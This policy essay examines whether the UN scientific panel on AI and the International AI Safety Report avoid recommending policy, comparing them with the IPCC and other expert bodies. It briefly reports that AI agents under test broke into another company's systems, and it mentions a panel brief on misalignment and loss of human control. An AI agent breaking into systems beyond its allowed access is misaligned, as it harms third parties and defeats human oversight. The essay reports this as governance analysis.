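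Governments question the co-chairs up to twice a year but have no say over the text. They discuss policy in a separate forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. At the launch of the panel's first report that month, several reporters asked why it made no recommendations. One said that 30 years ago the IPCC had also mostly explained the science, that "it didn't work", and that many of its experts had since begun telling governments what to do. Bengio replied that facts and preferences are different and that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted", according to the United Nations transcript. He mentioned the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries and said that people who had seen it advised the panel to keep science and policy apart. Ressa argued that leaving out recommendations makes the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

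### Does the panel keep to its rule?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July. In September it published a brief on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It wrote the brief because agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The table sorts statements from both texts into the three kinds, along with one that the panel credits to the 2026 Safety Report.

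| Statement | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary report: "In 2025, 91% of notable AI models originated from the private sector" | Descriptive | It reports a count. |
| Safety Report, as cited by the panel: policymakers must decide on thin evidence or wait until it may be too late | Descriptive | It describes a dilemma without choosing a side. |
| Brief: no single country or organisation sees enough AI incidents to spot every pattern | Descriptive | It supports sharing reports of incidents but does not call for it. |
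| Preliminary report: wider access to computing power and investment in more languages "would reduce dependency for lagging countries" | Conditional | It links means to a goal that governments may or may not have. |
| Brief: civil liability is "one established way to place some costs of unsafe activity" on those responsible | Conditional | It describes what one option would achieve, and the brief adds difficulties. |
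| Preliminary report: "Legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems" | Conditional in form | It names one means as necessary, which rules out relying on voluntary measures. |
| Preliminary report: AI that acts on its own is "a step change that demands action" | Prescriptive | It calls for action but does not say which. |
| Preliminary report: "Governance should not only target content moderation" but also what makes disinformation profitable | Prescriptive | It tells governments what to aim at. |

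The panel broke its own rule against prescribing policy in places, sometimes with a plain "should". The chapter on human rights opens with the "most urgent governance shift required", which is to regulate the design of systems that persuade and manipulate people as well as what those systems produce. Ressa called this the "strongest directional claim in our report" at the same press conference where she said that the panel does not prescribe policy. The panel also describes a UN-based platform for talks between companies, governments and scientists as "one promising option". Governments may well agree, but the panel is awkwardly placed to judge that option because it is itself a UN body.

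Most of the 40-member panel's prescriptions are too general to commit a government to a particular law, so they probably do little damage. They probably got into the report because, by Ressa's account, the members wrote it in about a month and a half and no government approved it. An IPCC plenary would almost certainly have questioned the word "should". Line-by-line approval lets governments weaken the science, but it also enforces the rule against prescribing policy. The UN panel has only its own editors to enforce that rule.

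The September brief follows the rule more closely. It discusses practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as possible options "rather than issuing recommendations", according to its web page, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), was less careful and quoted a panel member saying that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". The UN's news service then reported that the panel was calling for stronger safeguards, in a story carried by Global Issues as *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). That headline is wrong about the brief, though it fairly summarizes the quotation.

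Something similar happened in July, when António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, introduced the panel's report. The panel had set out the dilemma between acting on thin evidence and waiting too long. Guterres resolved it by saying "Do not wait" (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). He then left the room out of respect for the panel's independence. He was entitled to draw that conclusion, since urging governments to act is part of his job and he presented it as his own message. But the panel's press release also carried his call to act "without delay", and *AI explained* (Dickinson, 2026), an article for the UN's news service, presented the findings under the headline "Why the world needs to act now".

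The co-chairs had already blurred the line between scientific assessment and policy recommendation. On 19 June Ressa told the General Assembly that the window to act was open and said "that is what we are asking you to do", according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). She also described the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people had to agree on it, which may suggest that the experts would have liked to go further.

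### Is the definition of AI neutral?

Some critics think the panel took sides before it considered any policy question. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to its definition of AI. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined an AI system as a machine-based system that pursues "human-defined objectives", but it dropped "human-defined" in 2023. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also omits the term but still describes AI as "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The UN panel defines AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither designers nor objectives.

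Salvaggio argues that the panel tried to be neutral with this wording but made a political choice. He says that if AI seems to act by itself, policymakers will ask what the system might do and forget to ask who built it that way. He connects the definition with Bengio's warnings that AI could threaten human survival, which Salvaggio thinks serve as free advertising for the industry.

Salvaggio is right that no definition is neutral, but that includes the one he prefers. "Human-defined objectives" fits badly with systems that pick up unintended goals in training, which is one of the main risks the panel has to assess. His claim that the report erases responsibility is too strong. The preliminary report notes that many decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms", and Salvaggio quotes a line that attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment.

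A disclaimer in the September brief bears on his criticism, although the panel does not present it as a reply. The panel writes there that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, which follows from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) quote this passage in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, but object that the brief goes on to describe agents as if they had motives and treats a company's failure of oversight mainly as a technical problem with the model. They argue that existing liability for corporate misconduct is reason enough to act, without appealing to disputed catastrophes.

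The panel did discuss liability, along with the difficulty of proving causation and defining reasonable care. Tucker and colleagues therefore disagree with it about emphasis, and they are arguing for a policy of their own. Still, their complaint shows how much a panel can influence the debate without recommending anything, by choosing which incident to examine first and how many pages to give each explanation.

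### Bengio's two chairs

Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and campaigns on AI policy. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. At the July launch he told reporters that he and Ressa were both active in policy debates outside the UN, because scientists' "voice matters".

There is a good case for allowing this. Bengio is open about his opinions, which makes him an open advocate in Pielke's sense, and experiments on individual scientists suggest that open advocacy usually reduces trust in them only slightly. UN panel members serve in a personal capacity, and Bengio needs the agreement of colleagues from countries as far apart politically as the United States, China and Russia. A rule against advocacy might also drive away the people who know the subject best, many of whom have taken public positions on it.

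The case against rests more on Bengio's position than on his opinions. The 2010 review of the IPCC warned that audiences may take a leader's personal view for the institution's, and Bengio leads two institutions. Salvaggio, for example, treats a disputed definition that 40 people agreed on as a sign of one co-chair's politics. Because Bengio leads both bodies, it is also harder to treat their assessments as independent. The UN panel cites the Safety Report for several of its findings, including the evidence dilemma, so a government that distrusts Bengio's judgement cannot simply turn to the other body for a second opinion.

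These objections apply more strongly to a chair than to an ordinary member, and more strongly still to someone who chairs two bodies. Saying "this is only my opinion" does not fully answer them. When a reporter at the launch asked what would happen if governments ignored the report, Ressa replied that the matter would then have to go to the people. She added that she was speaking "not as a panel chair", although she was answering a question about the panel's report at its press conference.

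## Does the comparison with climate hold?

Both AI bodies avoid recommending policy, as the IPCC does, but neither copied the IPCC's procedures. This is partly because AI differs from climate in how fast it changes, what evidence exists, who holds that evidence and how far experts agree. The founders of the AI bodies also chose not to require government approval of what they publish, which the IPCC does require.

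| | Climate (IPCC) | AI (both bodies) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Cycles of five to seven years | Annual reports, with shorter texts in between |
| Evidence | Mostly peer-reviewed research | Many preprints and company reports, and widely differing forecasts |
| Access | Mostly public data | Companies hold much of the newest data |
| Agreement | Broad on the physics, weaker on policy | Weak on the largest risks |
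| Government approval | Line by line | None |

### Speed

A slow reporting cycle suits climate science fairly well, because the physics of warming does not change between reports. AI systems can change a great deal in months. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, who lead the Safety Report, wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the field moves "far too fast for a single annual report". They published the first edition in January 2025 and interim updates that October and November, ahead of the second edition.

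The September brief from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI shows that a scientific panel can respond quickly to events, but with less review. The panel published it on 21 September 2026, soon after the break-in that prompted it. For its last mitigation report, the IPCC needed more than four months just to choose the authors. The AI panel issued its brief as an "advance unedited version", and such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. No team can put a text written in weeks through two rounds of outside review and answer tens of thousands of comments, as the IPCC does.

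The panel finds it harder to keep the non-prescription rule when it works in haste, as the stray "should" in its preliminary report showed. But the pace of AI is also a reason to have the rule, because a recommendation can go out of date while a parliament is still turning it into law. A conditional statement can go out of date too, but its conditions are stated, so readers can check whether they still apply.

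### Evidence

AI researchers often publish important work without waiting for peer review. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) points out that an assessment that ignored this work would miss much of what governments need to know. The Safety Report therefore cites unreviewed sources. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025), the report's writers select these sources by originality, impact and openness about methods, limitations and opposing views. These criteria are sensible, but they leave the writers to make a decision that journals would otherwise share, and anyone who dislikes a finding can accuse them of choosing convenient preprints.

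The comparison is weaker for forecasts. Bommasani mentions experts who expected AI to replace all human labour by 2027 and others who regard it as an important but normal technology. Climate projections also depend on guesses about what people will do, but they start from well-tested physics. Forecasts about AI and jobs have no comparable basis, since the effects depend on what companies build and how people use it.

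In this respect, assessing AI is more like the work of the IPCC's Working Group III, which critics accused of steering policy through its bioenergy pathways, than that of Working Group I. An "IPCC for AI" would probably resemble Working Group III too, although people who want one usually have in mind the panel that established that humans are warming the planet. An AI panel that compares possible futures needs to explain why it chose those futures and which ones it left out.

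### Access

AI developers hold many of the test results for their newest systems, along with data on how people use them and details of what has gone wrong, whereas no oil company owns the temperature record. Pouget and colleagues note that the 2024 interim edition of the Safety Report had no way to take in unpublished company data. They suggest that trusted intermediaries, such as national AI safety institutes, collect the data, remove what is commercially sensitive and pass on the rest. Governments could require companies to report, or offer legal protection to those that do.

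Four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for large US technology firms, and critics have accused some of those firms of suppressing their own researchers' unwelcome findings, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. These members know the systems better than most academics do, and they must disclose their interests. They are a small minority, but a small minority has more influence in a body that looks for wording all 40 members can accept.

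The non-prescription rule reduces this conflict of interest, because company employees do not have to recommend laws for their own employers. But it does not address selective disclosure. If a company shares only the results that make its safeguards look good, the panel can accurately describe everything it has seen and still mislead its readers. The panel could partly remedy this by listing the data it requested but did not receive. Companies would find such a list uncomfortable, but it would be purely descriptive and therefore consistent with the rule.

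### Agreement

Bommasani argues that the AI field has many ways to produce evidence and a good way to summarize it, the Safety Report, but no way to form a consensus. The paper proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, take on this role. NeurIPS could set up a standing working group, invite papers that try to resolve disagreements, and hold debates, surveying researchers before and after.

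Bommasani has narrower questions in mind than "AI policy". One is which tests of AI systems are reliable. This matters because the EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them by methods "reflecting the state of the art", and someone has to decide which methods qualify. Another is whether laws should single out models by the computing power used to train them. Some researchers defend such thresholds, others consider them a poor guide to risk, and some would combine them with other measures. Bommasani leaves aside whether governments should regulate AI at all.

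The work on tests is a science arbiter's task, and a conference could do it well because many of the people who design tests attend. Setting thresholds is less purely scientific, because a lower threshold burdens more developers but lets fewer dangerous models through. NeurIPS also depends heavily on the AI industry for money and participants. Bommasani thinks the conference can manage this dependence much as it manages conflicts of interest in reviewing papers. That seems optimistic, because such procedures can keep a reviewer away from a colleague's paper but help little when a large share of the people in the room have the same interest.

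Seeking consensus can also lead a panel to understate risks. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse and three colleagues argued that climate scientists, including those who write for the IPCC, tend to err "on the side of least drama". They attributed this largely to scientific norms such as restraint and moderation. Bommasani reports a related criticism of the IPCC's procedures, that authors who need to agree focus on outcomes they can quantify and may leave out or play down the extremes. In AI, experts disagree most about the extreme risks, so a consensus text is likely to be weakest on the outcomes that would do the most harm.

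Pouget and colleagues report that Ireland's representative on the Safety Report's advisory panel filed a short dissent from the interim edition, objecting that its tone was "excessively negative", whereas other critics find AI assessors too cautious. Publishing such dissents is compatible with the non-prescription rule and gives readers more information than a sentence everyone can accept. A minister deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster needs to know if a third of the experts take it seriously, even when the rest do not.

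### The dispute over government approval

Governments find it harder to disown a text they have approved. Pouget and colleagues add that negotiating the text is useful in itself because it brings officials and scientists together. But negotiation takes time and can weaken the findings. Critics have accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of political compromise.

Pouget and colleagues concluded that no single report could be fast, rigorous and politically accepted, so they proposed two. The UN would produce a broad report on the risks and benefits of AI every few years, with governments involved as they are in the IPCC. Independent scientists would write a narrower annual report on the risks of advanced AI, hosted by another organisation, such as the OECD or the International Science Council. The two teams could share experts and meet regularly, but neither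 would wait for the other.

Governments adopted only half of this plan. The Safety Report continued much as proposed, but without a permanent international host. But the UN also created a second panel, made up of independent scientists with an annual deadline. Pouget and colleagues had warned against this combination because a scientist-led UN report might cover AI risks less thoroughly than a specialist one and still lack the political support that government involvement brings.

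The UN panel took this form after a dispute between richer and poorer countries. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the dispute in the article for the Council on Foreign Relations. The bloc wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration and governance, and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke was on one side of the dispute, but the public record fits his account. When the General Assembly created the panel, the European Union said it had consistently given priority to scientific independence, while the bloc's spokesman stressed "full inclusion" and said its members had shown "considerable flexibility", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

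Many developing countries wanted climate negotiations moved out of the IPCC in 1990, and they probably had a similar reason for now asking for more government involvement in a scientific panel on AI. Countries with few experts have less influence wherever experts decide, so they look for a body in which each state has an equal voice. Richer countries could insist on independence without losing much influence, since they have more of the researchers and most of the companies. Their argument was still a good one, because if a small country had a channel for getting its needs considered, a powerful country could use the same channel to try to get a finding removed.

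The standoff over the next IPCC reports supports the richer countries' position. Governments that approve a report's text tend to control its timetable too, and the IPCC's members have failed six times to agree on theirs. Such a delay is harmful in climate policy, but it would make an annual AI report useless. However, the standoff also suggests that governments take the IPCC's reports seriously, and the AI panel lacks that standing.

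Governments also failed to agree on detailed rules for the UN panel and left most of its procedures open. At the IPCC, a plenary of member states settles such matters. In February 2026 Britain urged the UN panel's new members to agree among themselves how to write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they agreed. The panel could use that freedom to write down a test for prescriptive statements, which the IPCC has never had.

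### How states voted

The Assembly had created the panel without a vote, but the United States requested one on appointing its members on 12 February 2026. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. America's European allies voted in favour, according to Newsday. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian expert, who it said managed a leading state-owned bank.

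The US delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. The United States also declined to back the second edition of the Safety Report, which the UN did not produce, after backing the first. It has withdrawn from the IPCC as well, so the country where most leading AI companies are based now supports none of the three assessments. None of them recommends policy, and governments control the text of only one, so neither avoiding recommendations nor independence from governments was enough to keep US support. Different wording would not have met the objection to the UN panel, which was that the UN should not be doing this work.

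A closer vote followed in November 2026, when a committee of the Assembly approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions, while Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports 42. The draft covers support for the panel, among other things, and the full Assembly is due to consider it in December. The vote is poor evidence that the panel has lost support. The European Union complained that the text was an attempt to influence a separate UN process in advance, and Canada called its own objections mainly procedural. Mexico voted in favour but asked states to respect the panel's existing mandate. The vote does show how easily states split into rival blocs over AI, and recommendations from the panel would give them more to disagree about.

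### When clear evidence may come too late

The hardest problem for a purely descriptive report is the dilemma the UN panel described, between acting on thin evidence and waiting too long. When the panel released its preliminary report, Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). People can draw opposite conclusions from this descriptive statement. Those who think developers must prove their systems safe will want to stop them, while those who think critics must prove the danger will see no reason to act yet.

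The best argument for laying out options is that if a panel describes only the risks, waiting can look neutral, although it is a choice with its own drawbacks. A panel that lists options would include waiting and describe the harm it might do. It could also sort measures by how easily a government could reverse them. A government can drop a rule on reporting incidents if it proves pointless, but nobody can recall a model once the public has downloaded it. Such comparisons help people who disagree about the size of the risk, and they do not require the panel to choose for them.

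One argument for restraint is that the evidence on policies is often as thin as the evidence on risks, so a table of options may make guesses look official. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the UN University notes in Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* that countries also differ in how widely they use AI and how much risk they accept. Fournier-Tombs wants the panel's work to help countries judge whether their policies reduce risk, while the panel stays neutral on which ones to adopt. A policy brief by Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, adds that scientific bodies keep their credibility by leaving regulation to others.

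These arguments count more against recommending a policy or ranking several than against listing them. A panel can list an option and state that nobody knows how well it works, which a government about to adopt it would want to know. Ranking the options requires a judgment about how much risk to accept while the evidence accumulates, and that is a question of values even when the decision is urgent.

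### Radiation and ozone

The UN's committee on atomic radiation stays further from policy decisions than the IPCC does. The General Assembly set it up in 1955, and scientists from 31 countries now assess how much radiation people receive and how it affects them. Governments supply data and comment on drafts but do not approve them. The committee leaves safety standards to bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. Velasco and colleagues think this separation has helped it keep states' trust through periods of international tension.

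The UN AI Panel already resembles this committee in some ways, since it too reports to the Assembly and needs no government's approval for its text. Pouget and colleagues doubt that the model suits AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee does not address the technology's economic benefits. A committee that only describes the science also works well for radiation because other bodies have the job of turning its findings into standards. No international agency has that job for AI, so a finding may be sound and relevant without anyone being responsible for acting on it.

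The panels that serve the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, are much more directly involved in decisions. The treaty's members must review its controls at least every four years with the help of expert assessments. The panel on technology and economics, which has many members from industry, also recommends whether to grant countries' requests for exemptions, for example to keep using a banned chemical where it has no good substitute.

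The IPCC's rule would bar it from making recommendations as the ozone experts do, but those experts do not choose the policy. Governments have already agreed to phase out the chemicals and have set the criteria for exemptions. The experts advise whether a request meets those criteria, so their recommendation is in effect conditional on what governments have already decided.

No treaty sets comparable goals for AI, but some laws do. The EU, for example, requires state-of-the-art testing. If experts advised a regulator that a particular test fell short of that standard, they would be making a recommendation, but lawmakers would have chosen the goal.
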